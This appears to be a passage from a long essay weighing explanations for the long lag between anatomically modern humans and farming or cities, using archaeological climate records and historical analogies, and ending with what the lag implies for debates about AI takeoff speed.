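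The case for climate as a cause of early innovation depends heavily on the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort, the two South African stone tool industries that appeared and vanished. *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change* (Ziegler, Simon and colleagues, 2013) compared the dates of these industries with the climate record in a core of seabed mud from about 95 kilometers off the Eastern Cape. Heavy rain breaks rock down into iron-rich soil, which rivers wash out to sea, so more iron relative to potassium in the mud indicates a wetter climate on land.

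The core showed abrupt wet phases that seem to match cold spells in the far north. Greenland ice cores record temperature changes of up to 10°C, often within decades. During the cold spells, the tropical rain belt moved south, so much of Africa dried out while South Africa got more rain. Ziegler and colleagues found that both industries coincided with wet phases, and that the Howiesons Poort ended as the region turned dry. They suggested that people flourished in this wet refuge, met more often and invented more.

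The dates match only loosely. Ziegler and colleagues date one cold spell to between 72,800 and 71,500 years ago and the Still Bay to between 71,900 and 71,000. On these dates, the Still Bay lasted 900 years, and more than half of it came after the cold spell had ended. The researchers also adjusted the core's timescale by up to 1,800 years to fit well-dated cave deposits in China, which is twice the length of the Still Bay. If Tribolo and colleagues are right that the Still Bay at Diepkloof is about 109,000 years old, it is older than the whole core.

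Dates from Blombos Cave have the same problem. *The Small Mammal Sequence from the c. 76–72 ka Still Bay Levels* lists optical dates for the Still Bay layers from about 69,000 to 77,000 years ago, most with errors of 3,000 to 5,000 years. Dates from burnt stone range from 67,000 to 105,000 years ago. At least two wet phases, about 77,000 and 72,000 years ago, fall within the optical range alone, so the industry would appear to match a wet phase even if rainfall had no influence on it.

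Roberts, Henshilwood and colleagues (2016), in *Climate, Environment and Early Human Innovation*, took their climate record from the same layers as the artifacts, so they did not have to match separate timescales. The chemistry of ostrich eggshell reflects what the bird ate and how dry its surroundings were. The team analyzed 83 pieces from Blombos and 42 from Klipdrift Shelter, 45 kilometers to the west.

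The land around Blombos had become drier by about 90,000 years ago. People there processed ochre before then, and made shell beads and bone tools well after, about 77,000 to 73,000 years ago. At Klipdrift, the climate varied greatly while Howiesons Poort toolmaking stayed much the same, although people used more quartz during one dry, grassy phase. The link between climate and diet was clearer, since people at both sites ate more shellfish and more kinds of animal as the land dried. Roberts and colleagues found no evidence that climate had directly driven the new technology or ornaments.

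Each piece of eggshell records only a short part of one bird's life, so the samples could have missed a brief wet phase. The two caves also have a different rainfall pattern from the Eastern Cape. Researchers also disagree about the climate during the Howiesons Poort. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* places it in a period of drying, while Ziegler and colleagues describe the same period as particularly wet.

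### The Cape coast as a refuge

Curtis Marean has emphasized the richness of South Africa's southern coast. People lived there during cold periods when much of Africa could support very few. According to *Phytoliths as an indicator of early modern humans plant gathering strategies*, they had edible bulbs and tubers, abundant shellfish, and herds that grazed on a plain now under the sea. *Lithic technological responses to Late Pleistocene glacial cycling at Pinnacle Point* explains that where food is dense and predictable, foragers should move less, defend their territory and become more numerous. They would then have more reason to wear something that identified their group.

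However, symbolic objects did not appear as soon as people began eating seafood. People were eating shellfish at Pinnacle Point 164,000 years ago, more than 60,000 years before the earliest known paint-making at Blombos. Neanderthals were also eating shellfish at Bajondillo Cave, in southern Spain, about 150,000 years ago, according to *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals*. The large shells at South African sites suggest that few people were gathering them. A refuge at the southern tip of the continent can't explain the Moroccan beads, some of which are older than any from Blombos.

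The coast may be prominent partly because of where evidence survives. *67,000 years of coastal engagement at Panga ya Saidi, eastern Africa* notes that most African sites with marine remains are in the far north and far south, and record only short periods of occupation. The refuge is a good explanation for why people stayed on the Cape coast through the cold periods, but a weaker one for why their behavior changed.

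### Unstable climates and wider habitats

The anthropologist Richard Potts argues that unpredictable environments favored adaptable people. At Olorgesailie, in Kenya, the earliest Middle Stone Age tools appeared as swings between wet and dry became stronger and other species replaced many of the large mammals. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) applies similar reasoning to culture. Genes can adapt to a climate that changes over tens of thousands of years, but they evolve too slowly to keep up with one that changes every few centuries. Learning from others works much faster, so rapid swings would favor large brains and more reliance on culture. Richerson and his colleagues point out that brains grew as these swings became stronger over the past 400,000 to 800,000 years.

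They also note that the second half of the last ice age had the most frequent rapid climate swings yet found. These swings might explain why human populations began to grow about 50,000 years ago, and why late Neanderthals also seem to have changed their behavior faster. A mutation in our own species would not explain the change in Neanderthals. But the climate explanation doesn't fit the earliest beads, which people made long before the swings peaked. Two trends that rise together over hundreds of thousands of years are also weak evidence that one caused the other.

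People may instead have become able to live in more kinds of places. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) combined 479 dated layers from African sites with reconstructions of past climate and vegetation. It compared a statistical model in which people always preferred the same conditions with one in which their preferences could change. To allow for the larger number of recent sites, the team drew 100 smaller samples spread evenly over time. The model with changing preferences fitted better in 91 of them.

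From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used the forests of western and central Africa and the deserts in the north. Climate change alone does not explain this expansion, so people must have become able to cope with a wider range of conditions. The Max Planck Society's *Before dispersing out of Africa, humans learned to thrive in diverse habitats* suggests that contact between groups and exchanging ideas may have helped. It also notes that people left Africa and successfully settled elsewhere between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago, even though the easiest route out was harder then than it had been earlier.

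The data are sparse and include only two sites in tropical rainforest. Sampling evenly across time can't make up for old forest sites that have decayed or haven't been found. If the expansion was real, it helps explain the dispersal from Africa, but it came too late to explain the first ornaments. Hallett and colleagues don't know what caused it, though they think unstable climates may have contributed.

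In *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2025) tried to connect climate with population and contact across Africa by simulating how climate would have moved, divided and joined groups over the past 200,000 years. They chose the simulations that best matched the genomes of African hunter-gatherers. The results also predicted differences among 45 skulls that the team had not used to build the model, which is good evidence that the model captures something real about past populations.

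The match with artifacts is less convincing. In the model, northwestern Africa has more people and more contact at about 185,000, 160,000 and 137,000 years ago, so any bead made between 185,000 and 137,000 years ago would be within 12,500 years of a favorable period. The model also shows a period of contact across Africa between 70,000 and 65,000 years ago, which the team links to the Still Bay and Howiesons Poort industries. Dates from Jacobs and colleagues place that period almost exactly in the gap between the two. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues warn that such matches don't show causation, and they list several exceptions.

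Climate probably affected where people lived and whom they met, and so what they could learn. But the dates are too uncertain to show that any particular change in climate led to any particular invention.

### Why the ice age may have prevented farming

The evidence that climate delayed farming is much stronger. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, set out an argument that goes roughly as follows:

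1. During the last ice age, the climate was dry and changed sharply within decades or centuries.
2. The air contained less carbon dioxide, so plants grew less and needed more water.
3. People need thousands of years to develop a way of life based on a few crops, and ice-age conditions never stayed the same for long enough.
4. The Holocene was wetter and steadier and had more carbon dioxide, so farming became possible in many places.
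5. Farmers can feed more people from the same land than foragers can, so farming tended to spread wherever it worked.

Ice cores supply much of the evidence for the first two steps. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that carbon dioxide rose from about 190 parts per million in the last ice age to about 250 at the start of the Holocene. At those levels, carbon dioxide limits how fast plants grow. Leaves take in carbon dioxide and lose water through pores, and fossil leaves from the ice age have more of these pores. In two models of world vegetation, the land stored 33% less carbon (in one) and 60% less (in the other) at the coldest point of the ice age than in the Holocene.

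Greenland ice records climate changes lasting little more than a decade, even in layers 80,000 years old. Long climate swings began and ended abruptly, and were interrupted by large warm or cold spikes that often lasted only ten or twenty years. Climate variation on all timescales up to 150 years fell sharply between the coldest part of the ice age and the Holocene.

The argument requires similar climate swings farther south than Greenland, where people could have farmed. Seabed cores from off southern California suggest that water temperatures varied by about 8°C in the ice age, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Pollen from southern Italy and sediments from the Arabian Sea and the tropical Atlantic show swings that match Greenland's. These records don't measure harvests, so Richerson and colleagues had to estimate how crops would have fared from modern losses. Bad weather now destroys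 about 10% of a typical country's crops, and they thought floods and droughts that come once a century today might have come once a decade in the ice age.

Foragers could cope with such weather by eating whatever plants did well that year. Farmers depend on a few species, and stored grain can carry them through a winter but not through several failed harvests. This also explains how unstable weather could have favored culture, as Richerson and his co-authors proposed in 2024, while preventing farming. People who could change their habits quickly would have done better than those who committed themselves to one crop.

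The Natufians, foragers in what is now Israel and nearby countries, began living in villages and gathering wild wheat and barley sometime after 14,500 years ago, when the climate was warm. They went back to moving around during the Younger Dryas, a return to cold and unstable conditions near the end of the ice age, from 12,900 to 11,600 years ago. Carbon dioxide kept rising through this period, so a shortage of it can't explain the change, and unstable weather is a better explanation.

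Some archaeologists think hunger during the Younger Dryas instead drove the Natufians to plant the first crops. Richerson and colleagues answer that the ice age contained about 15 similar climate reversals, none of which led to farming, and that most later farmers started farming without one. The earlier reversals did not affect people who already lived in villages and depended on wild grain, so this answer isn't decisive. But a local crisis in western Asia can't explain why farming elsewhere also began only in the Holocene.

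Richerson and colleagues also reject the idea that farming had to wait until the world slowly filled with people. In a simple model of population growth, the time needed to go from a fraction *p*₀ of the number the land can support to a larger fraction *p* is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*))]

where *r* is the yearly growth rate when food is plentiful. At 1% a year, a population goes from 1% of the limit to 99% in only about 920 years. Ice-age people therefore had many occasions to run short of food and look for more. The limit itself could rise only as fast as people found better ways to get food, and Richerson and colleagues think that unstable weather held this process back.

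Competition between farmers and foragers, the last step of the argument, worked slowly. Farming took about 4,000 years to spread from western Asia to the Atlantic coast of Europe, and people in southern Sweden and the American Great Basin gave it up for a time. Richerson and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that early farmers in western Asia had multiplied no faster than foragers in western North America. They now think farming's large population advantage is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene.

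### Farming in many places

If a worldwide change in climate made farming possible, people in separate regions should have started farming only after that change. The table shows when people in six regions came to rely heavily on plants or live in villages, and when they farmed. The dates are those Richerson and colleagues used in 2001.

| Region | Heavy use of wild plants, or village life | Farming |
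|---|---|---|
| Western Asia | Villages after 14,500 years ago | Soon after 11,600 years ago |
| Northern China | New tools for gathering and hunting about 11,600 years ago | Well established by 8,500 years ago |
| Mexico | People stayed mobile for a long time | Squash about 10,000 years ago, maize about 6,200 |
| Eastern North America | Before farming, but date uncertain | About 6,000 years ago |
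| Japan | Villages by 11,000 years ago | Rice from the mainland about 2,500 years ago |
| California | Seed grinding important after 4,500 years ago | None before European settlement |

Richerson and colleagues counted seven well-understood places where farming began independently and two doubtful ones, New Guinea and the Amazon. In the seven, people domesticated different local plants and had no farming neighbors when they started. All seven origins fall within the Holocene. If each had been equally likely to happen at any time in the past 50,000 years, the chance of all seven falling in the Holocene would be about 1 in 28,000. This calculation exaggerates the evidence for a common cause, because knowledge of plants was probably growing everywhere, making later dates more likely. Even so, such similar timing points to one, and the change in climate is the obvious candidate.

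Climate does not explain the differences among regions. People in eastern North America began farming more than 5,000 years after the climate settled, and those in California never did. Richerson and colleagues suggest many reasons for such delays, including a lack of suitable plants, disease and customs that were slow to change. These allow the theory to fit almost any starting date within the Holocene. The theory does predict that nobody established lasting farming during the ice age, which evidence could disprove but so far has not.

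### The last warm period

The last interglacial, a warm period between the two most recent ice ages, lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* already existed, but archaeologists have found no sign of farming from this period, or even of tools for gathering plants intensively. This suggests that a good climate alone may not have been enough for farming to begin.

One reply is that people in the last interglacial were not yet capable of farming. In 2001 Richerson and colleagues thought this very likely, because people of that time seemed to behave in archaic ways. Later evidence has made this reply much weaker. The Bizmoune beads are probably older than the last interglacial, and the abilities that all living peoples share seem to go back at least 120,000 to 135,000 years. Later genetic changes could still have mattered, but nobody has identified one that farming required.

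The last interglacial may have been less stable than the Holocene, but the evidence is mixed. Antarctic ice shows a short peak of warmth in the last interglacial and a long plateau in the Holocene. One Greenland core seemed to show strong swings, but a second core nearby did not match it, and moving ice may have disturbed the layers. Other records suggest that the climate was stable for about 10,000 years, from 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. In the Holocene, the same length of time was enough for people nearly everywhere outside the coldest regions to take up farming or intensive plant gathering. Carbon dioxide was higher in the last interglacial than in the Holocene, so a shortage of it does not explain the absence of farming.

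A better reply is that people in the last interglacial did not yet know enough to farm. Farmers need ways to grind, cook and store plants, and a diet that makes up for the protein most plants lack. By the start of the Holocene, people had another 100,000 years of experience. They had basic tools for processing plants at least 10,000 years before it began, and those tools became much more common after 15,000 years ago. Small populations might also have lost such skills in earlier times. The lack of suitable tools in the last interglacial fits this reply, but people who had the knowledge and no reason to use it would also have lacked those tools.

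There were also fewer places where farming could have started during the last interglacial. *Homo sapiens* lived on every continent except Antarctica at the beginning of the Holocene. In the last interglacial, it lived mainly in Africa, with some people in western Asia, and according to Hallett and colleagues it had not yet spread widely into Africa's forests and deserts. Most of the independent centers of farming were in regions our species had not yet reached. Even in the Holocene, people in Africa took up farming later than people in western Asia. A single warm period with few people in few regions could easily have passed without anyone farming, even if they were as capable as we are.

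The climate theory therefore can't explain the whole delay by itself, but it leaves much less time for other theories to explain. Ice-age conditions prevailed for most of the 189,000 years between the usual date for modern anatomy and the first farms. If farming was impossible under those conditions, the main period left to explain is the last interglacial, which lasted roughly 15,000 years.

### Renfrew's answer

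A suitable climate doesn't explain what people did once they had settled. Renfrew thought settled life gave them new ideas because it gave them new things to deal with. Someone who has sown a field or raised a flock has a reason to claim it. A house can keep other people out, so a family can store grain and hides in it. When the parents die, somebody has to inherit the house, the animals and the land. Renfrew noted that many hunter-gatherer societies had no idea of property that an owner could sell or leave to an heir.

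Ownership is what the philosopher John Searle called an institutional fact, one that is true only because people accept it. A sheep belongs to someone only because others recognize the claim, just as a piece of wood is a chess king only because players follow the rules of chess. Trade, marriage and government also depend on such shared understandings.

Renfrew argued that many of these ideas began in physical experience, a process he called material engagement. The idea of weight, for example, probably came from holding an object in each hand and feeling that they balanced. People could then use a stone as a standard to measure different goods, and agree on how much of one was worth how much of another. People of the Indus Valley civilization were using stone cubes as weights nearly 4,000 years ago.

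He first thought this sequence might apply everywhere but later limited it to western Asia, the Indus Valley and Europe. People in Mesoamerica, for instance, developed calendars more precise than any in Europe or China before the telescope. Limiting the sequence makes his account more accurate but less able to explain a worldwide pattern, since each region would need its own history of ideas.

Merlin Donald emphasized memory. He thought early *Homo sapiens* had language and told stories, but that explicit theories came much later, with what he called external symbolic storage. Writing is the main example. A written record can hold more than anyone could remember, and people who never met its author can check it and add to it.

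Writing can help explain why knowledge grew so quickly in the past 5,000 years, but it came too late to explain farming. In Mesopotamia it came after the first cities. Renfrew wanted to extend Donald's idea of external memory to objects that stored meaning before writing. External memory could then be old enough to help explain farming, but the engraved ochre from Blombos might also count. If people have been storing symbols outside their heads for 75,000 years or more, the practice alone can't explain why life changed so late.

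Archaeological evidence supports part of Renfrew's account. In western Asia, the Natufians lived in villages before anyone farmed, and people built shrines and carved nearly life-sized human figures a few centuries before farming began. Settled life and shared beliefs could have helped lead to farming. In Mexico, however, people grew squash while still moving from place to place, so farming did not require village life.

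Foragers who settled down without farming are a harder test. The Jomon people of Japan lived in villages by 11,000 years ago, ate large amounts of acorns and other plants, and made huge quantities of pottery. They grew no clearly domesticated plants until about 3,000 years ago, and serious farming arrived from the mainland 500 years later. Native Californians also settled down and lived largely on acorns. Several groups shared a shell currency, so they evidently had a common measure of value without farms, cities or writing.

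These cases show that settled life and measured value did not reliably lead to cities, at least not within thousands of years. Renfrew's account also doesn't explain why people began to settle when they did, which climate explains better. But the climate had been fairly stable for more than 5,000 years before the first cities appeared in Mesopotamia, so it does little to explain their timing. Property, inheritance and shared institutions are more plausible causes of the first cities. To support this, archaeologists would need to identify which of these the Jomon lacked, using evidence other than the absence of Jomon cities.

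## What the lag implies about unused capacity

In Renfrew's explanation, as in most others, people already had minds capable of building cities but had to wait for something else, such as an idea of property. If so, a powerful new ability can exist for a very long time with little effect.

The reasoning applies to any optimizer, which is a process that searches for solutions and keeps the better ones. Natural selection, a culture and a brain are all optimizers. For the human brain, the argument runs as follows:

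1. By some early date, people had brains capable of everything that farming, cities and writing require.
2. That capacity then stayed roughly the same.
3. Farming, cities and writing appeared only much later.
4. If the capacity had been enough by itself, they would have appeared much sooner.
5. So it was not enough, and a shortage of something else, the bottleneck, caused the delay.

The table shows where the main explanations of the lag stand on this argument.

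| Explanation | Position on the argument | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| A late mutation (Klein) | Denies that the capacity was complete early | The capacity itself |
| Decayed or undiscovered evidence | Denies that symbols came late, but not that farming did | None for symbols |
| Late invention of language (Tattersall) | Accepts every step | Shared language |
| Small, scattered populations (Henrich) | Accepts every step | The number of people who share what they know |
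| Ice-age climate (Richerson and colleagues) | Accepts every step for farming, if people were already capable of it | A warm, steady climate |
| Settled life (Renfrew) | Accepts every step | Property and other shared ideas |
| Slow accumulation (Koppl and colleagues) | Denies that a sufficient capacity must work quickly | None, only time |

In the slow accumulation theory, the only thing that had to change was how much people knew, and they were producing that knowledge themselves all along. Knowledge is therefore a bottleneck only in a loose sense, and a long delay is not enough to show that people were waiting for anything outside their control.

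The lag suggests that capacity alone was not enough to produce modern behavior, but that is true of any ability, since even a brilliant toolmaker needs stone. The lag is no evidence for the more interesting claim that more intelligent people would have taken just as long, because if capacity never changed, nobody can observe what a change in it would have done.

What the lag implies about unused capacity depends on why it happened. In the simplest model of self-reinforcing invention, where technology *T* grows as d*T*/d*t* = *kT*², the wait is 1/(*kT*₀), so people who were twice as inventive would have waited 100,000 years instead of 200,000. But if ice-age weather ruined harvests too often for anyone to rely on a few crops, cleverer people might have waited almost as long.

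### Standing conditions and triggers

Planer and Pain analyze such claims using the interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, one thing causes another if, in at least some circumstances, somebody could change the second by changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route.

Under this definition, a great many things are causes. When someone lights a pile of wood with a match, the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of the fire as the match, since the wood would not have burned without it. But the oxygen was already there, while someone struck the match just before the fire started. Planer and Pain take their terms from the philosopher C. K. Waters, who called a cause like the match an actual difference maker and one like the oxygen a potential difference maker. In plainer terms, the oxygen is a standing condition and striking the match is a trigger.

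Which cause of farming counts as the trigger depends on what is being compared. Chimpanzees and people have very different brains, so the human brain is part of the reason that only people farm. Between the coldest part of the ice age and the Holocene, the climate changed greatly while people's abilities, as far as anyone knows, hardly changed, so the trigger was the climate, acting on people who already had the necessary brain. But compared with the last interglacial, which was also warm, the trigger was probably that people knew more and lived in more regions. There are therefore at least three reasonable answers to what caused farming, and researchers who give different ones may not disagree.

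Causes also differ in how finely they control their effects. A match only lights a gas burner, but turning the knob makes the flame higher or lower. Planer and Pain call a cause like the knob a specific cause. They doubt that inherited mental abilities could have been a specific cause of early beads and tools, which came and went. Population density and the risk of running out of food are better candidates, since both can rise and fall.

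Planer and Pain sketch, only as an illustration, a possible history in which the brain was a constant background condition, risk closely controlled behavior, and population density changed but did not. The evidence for risk comes mainly from comparing forager groups in different places, and it may not apply to changes over time in one place. The evidence for changes in population density is no better. One study they cite connects changes in *Homo sapiens* faces with growing social tolerance, and so perhaps with denser populations. It suggests a steady rise over the past 200,000 years, which would not explain why beads came and went.

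The theory can't establish that capacity stayed the same. Sterelny wrote that if a genetic change was necessary for modern behavior but not sufficient, it would be a much less interesting explanation. Planer and Pain reply that a necessary change might have happened long before, as a background condition, or during the period itself, as one of several triggers. They leave open which is right.

### Literacy

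Reading is the clearest example of a capacity that people had long before they used it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most of the world's adults could not read until the twentieth century, so natural selection has had little opportunity to shape the brain for reading. Yet children from every society can learn to read if someone teaches them. If they inherited that capacity from common ancestors, people could have learned to read at least 120,000 years ago.

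In one historical case, little changed except the presence of a script. In the early 1820s Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, completed written signs for the syllables of the Cherokee language. Within several years a large share of the Cherokee could read and write. Unlike the first scribes in Mesopotamia, Sequoyah already knew that writing was possible, because he had seen English speakers use it.

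The example also shows that "capacity" is ambiguous. An adult who grew up without writing can't read a page, however good their brain is, but as a child they had the capacity to learn. Planer and Pain mention the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's proposal that people acquire some of their mental abilities from their culture. A population could lose such an ability and regain it without any genetic change. If reading is one of these abilities, the claim that capacity stayed the same applies only to what children could learn, not to what adults could do.

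Most people's capacity to read went unused even after writing was invented, because for most of the past 5,000 years few people had schooling or anything to read.

Literacy does not help explain why the wait was so long. Nobody could read before writing existed, so we would still need to explain why nobody invented writing earlier.

### Wheels without carts

People in ancient Mesoamerica (much of Mexico and northern Central America) put wheels on small clay animals, but as far as archaeologists know, they never built carts. The idea was widespread. *Additional Evidence of Wheeled Toys in Mexico* (Lister 1947) lists finds from the Gulf coast, the area southeast of Mexico City and the valley of Oaxaca. Early researchers debated whether the figurines were toys. According to the magazine Cabinet, scholars now think they were mainly ritual objects, because people treated them with care and buried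 them as offerings at mounds.

The usual explanation for the absence of carts in Mesoamerica is that they would have been little use. The Bowers Museum points out that Mesoamericans had no oxen or horses, that their largest domesticated animals were small dogs and turkeys, and that much of the land is mountainous. Diehl and Mandeville (1987), in *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica*, likewise say that the region's cities and empires did not need wheels.

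The website Uncovered History objects that two of the figurines come from Teotihuacan, a city on a plain whose builders moved enormous quantities of stone and should have found handcarts useful. The objection has some force, but handcarts may be less obvious than they seem. People in Europe used ox carts for thousands of years before the wheelbarrow became common there in the Middle Ages.

An ideal test would have been to give Mesoamericans draft animals and nothing else. But the Spanish brought oxen along with finished carts, iron tools and a new government, so the later use of carts in Mexico doesn't show which of these mattered most.

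This case shows why the word "bottleneck" can mislead, since it suggests that people wanted a result and could not get it. Mesoamericans had the intelligence to build a cart, and even the basic idea, but perhaps no good reason to do so. The same may be true of early farming. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that foragers seem to have eaten better than the first farmers did. People who knew that seeds grow into plants could sensibly have kept foraging, and someone who assumes that farming was the goal would mistake their choice for a failure.

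### Electric motors

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described a much shorter and better documented delay. Factories had electric motors from the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American industry moved from this arrangement to separate motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. For much of that time, factories used a compromise called group drive, in which each motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. Owners often just added motors to their existing equipment.

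*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labor and capital used. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, so factories gained more in those ten years than in the previous thirty. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests that the causes were general rather than a few lucky inventions.

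David and Wright give several reasons for the wait. The old factories still worked, so replacing them would have lost money. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, as large power stations and regional networks expanded. In the 1920s, firms invested heavily in new buildings and could give every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could build light, single-story factories and arrange machines in the order the work was done. They could also change one department's layout without stopping the rest. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

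Changes in the labor market were a trigger alongside electrification. The United States had received more than a million European immigrants a year before 1914, but war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think that better factories and better use of labor reinforced each other. They had detailed records from the period and still found more than one cause, so archaeologists are unlikely to find a single cause for a change 50,000 years ago.

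The comparison with the human lag is imperfect because the capacity of electric technology changed during the wait, as it improved and became cheaper. The wait was also much shorter, at about 40 years compared with 189,000. The case is good evidence that a new technology may need many other changes before it has a large effect, but it doesn't show that such a delay could last for thousands of generations.

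### The stupidest possible species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws nearly the opposite lesson from human history. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization," and that we filled this role because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

The reasoning is that evolution usually raises intelligence slowly, whereas culture can change quickly. The first species intelligent enough for civilization would therefore build one before evolution could make it much more intelligent, so civilization should appear soon after a species becomes intelligent enough for it. But if people 200,000 years ago had minds like ours, they took 189,000 years even to start farming.

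LessWrong users have argued at length over what the lag implies. One objection to the idea that farming had to wait for greater intelligence is that the separate peoples who took it up in the Holocene are very unlikely to have crossed a threshold of intelligence together. Climate probably determined when farming began, and people had been intelligent enough long before.

Defenders of the claim accept that climate was the immediate trigger but reply that the last ice age was short on evolution's timescale. It lasted about 100,000 years, or 1.5% of the roughly 7 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even if ice-age conditions delayed farming throughout, intelligence had little time to rise far above the threshold.

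This is a good reply if intelligence rose at a fairly steady pace, because a delay that was short compared with the whole rise would allow only a small further increase. But it also lets "soon" cover a much longer time. Bostrom's claim could then be roughly right about how intelligent we are but useless for predicting how many thousands of years pass between a capacity and its effects.

The defenders also ask why nobody farmed in the warm period before the last ice age if people were already intelligent enough. They suggest that people were then just short of the intelligence needed for farming and reached it during the ice age, or that natural selection on them became stronger or changed direction. Both are possible, but that warm period differed from the present one in so many other ways that the lack of farming is weak evidence about people's intelligence.

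The lag causes a more serious problem for the claim that we are near the minimum ability needed to start a civilization. One reason to believe that claim is that earlier human species, such as Neanderthals, never started one. But *Homo sapiens* also went without one for nearly all of its existence, apparently while capable of it. The failure of earlier species to farm is therefore poor evidence that they couldn't have learned to, and the minimum could be well below our own ability.

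It is also doubtful that a species just above the threshold would be quick. The model of self-reinforcing invention has no threshold, because less inventive people simply take longer. Adding losses creates one. If people lose a fraction λ (lambda) of their techniques each year, and at the start gain a fraction *g*, their technology grows only if *g* is larger than λ. The time until takeoff is then

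*S* = (1/λ) ln[*g*/(*g* − λ)]

The table assumes that people lose one technique in 100,000 each year.

| Initial gains compared with losses | Years until takeoff |
|---|---|
| 1% higher | About 460,000 |
| 16% higher | About 198,000 |
| Twice as high | About 69,000 |
| Ten times as high | About 10,500 |

A species that is barely inventive enough to accumulate knowledge waits the longest, because it loses knowledge almost as fast as it gains it. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real rates. But they show that a long lag can fit Bostrom's claim if the bottleneck was the slow accumulation of knowledge. It fits less well if people were far above the threshold and waiting for the climate to change.

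*How minimal is our intelligence?* uses the history of cities to respond to the writer Gwern's suggestion that we should expect civilization's problems to be hard. A species that could solve them easily, Gwern reasons, would probably have started a civilization earlier, when it was less intelligent. The essay argues that climate and biology explain the timing better. Western Asia had many kinds of wild grain, which people can store for years, and civilization began after the climate settled. On this account, there is no reason to think that people 100,000 years ago would have built cities much sooner, even with all the genes for intelligence that we have now.

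*How minimal is our intelligence?* tries to explain why this did not happen in the last warm period by pointing to a gene that supposedly arose about 80,000 years ago. The gene let people make a fatty acid the brain needs from a wider range of foods, so they no longer had to live near the lakes and rivers of central Africa. This explanation fails because *Homo sapiens* had reached Israel and Morocco well before then. The essay also puts the average population density of foragers at one person per acre, nearly 700 times Kremer's estimate for the Americas in 1500, when many people there farmed.

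More broadly, the essay suggests that more food could raise a population's intelligence within a few generations, because brains use a great deal of energy and natural selection may favor people whose brains need less of it when food is scarce. In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that this would help Bostrom's side. If farming made people more intelligent before they built cities, they may have needed that extra intelligence to build them, and we could still be close to the minimum required. There is little direct evidence either way, since nobody can test the intelligence of people who lived 10,000 years ago.

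Another reader noted that thousands of years passed between the end of the ice age and the first cities, which is a long time for culture even if it is short for evolution. The essay's account of grain storage suggests that people were improving how they stored food in the meantime. They had simple stone storage pits by about 9500 BC. By 6000 BC they had buildings with raised floors and sealed pottery containers that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. A town needs stores like these to survive a run of bad harvests, and people could improve them gradually without becoming more intelligent.

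## Whether the inference carries over to AI

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how fast and smooth it will be, and both sides cite human origins. They usually begin with the gap between people and chimpanzees, which makes our species' rise look sudden, but the lag between modern anatomy and farming makes it look slow.

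### The gap between people and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, expects an AI takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, summarizes his case. A chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a person has about four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Natural selection had favored human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could later design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce a very wide range of abilities. AI might likewise improve for years with modest effects until a fairly small change greatly widens what it can do.

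Alexander also compares the timescales, though he calls the comparison forced. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when animals diversified. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. On that scale, the 189,000 years between modern anatomy and farming would pass in nine or ten days. The human rise was fast compared with evolution but slow compared with a human life, so the forecast depends on which of these two timescales AI development resembles.

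People with brains much like ours foraged for well over 100,000 years, and this delay is awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. He partly allows for it by saying that building a nuclear plant also took added knowledge, which could spread very quickly by evolutionary standards because it required no change in the brain. That seems right, but it means that the gap between the two species reflects both a better brain and everything people later learned, so we can't tell from it what the brain would have done alone.

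### What evolution was selecting for

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the best-known defense of a gradual takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. He predicts that world output will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would mean much faster growth than today's. He puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

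Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since their brains are only slightly worse in design than human brains but they have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replies that natural selection favored chimpanzees that left more offspring, and skill at science or at building on others' knowledge hardly affected that. Simple improvements in those skills could therefore go unmade for millions of years. Once conditions changed and the skills began to aid reproduction, large gains came quickly. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to open a sales department. In Christiano's view, AI developers should make such improvements as they go, because they constantly select for usefulness.

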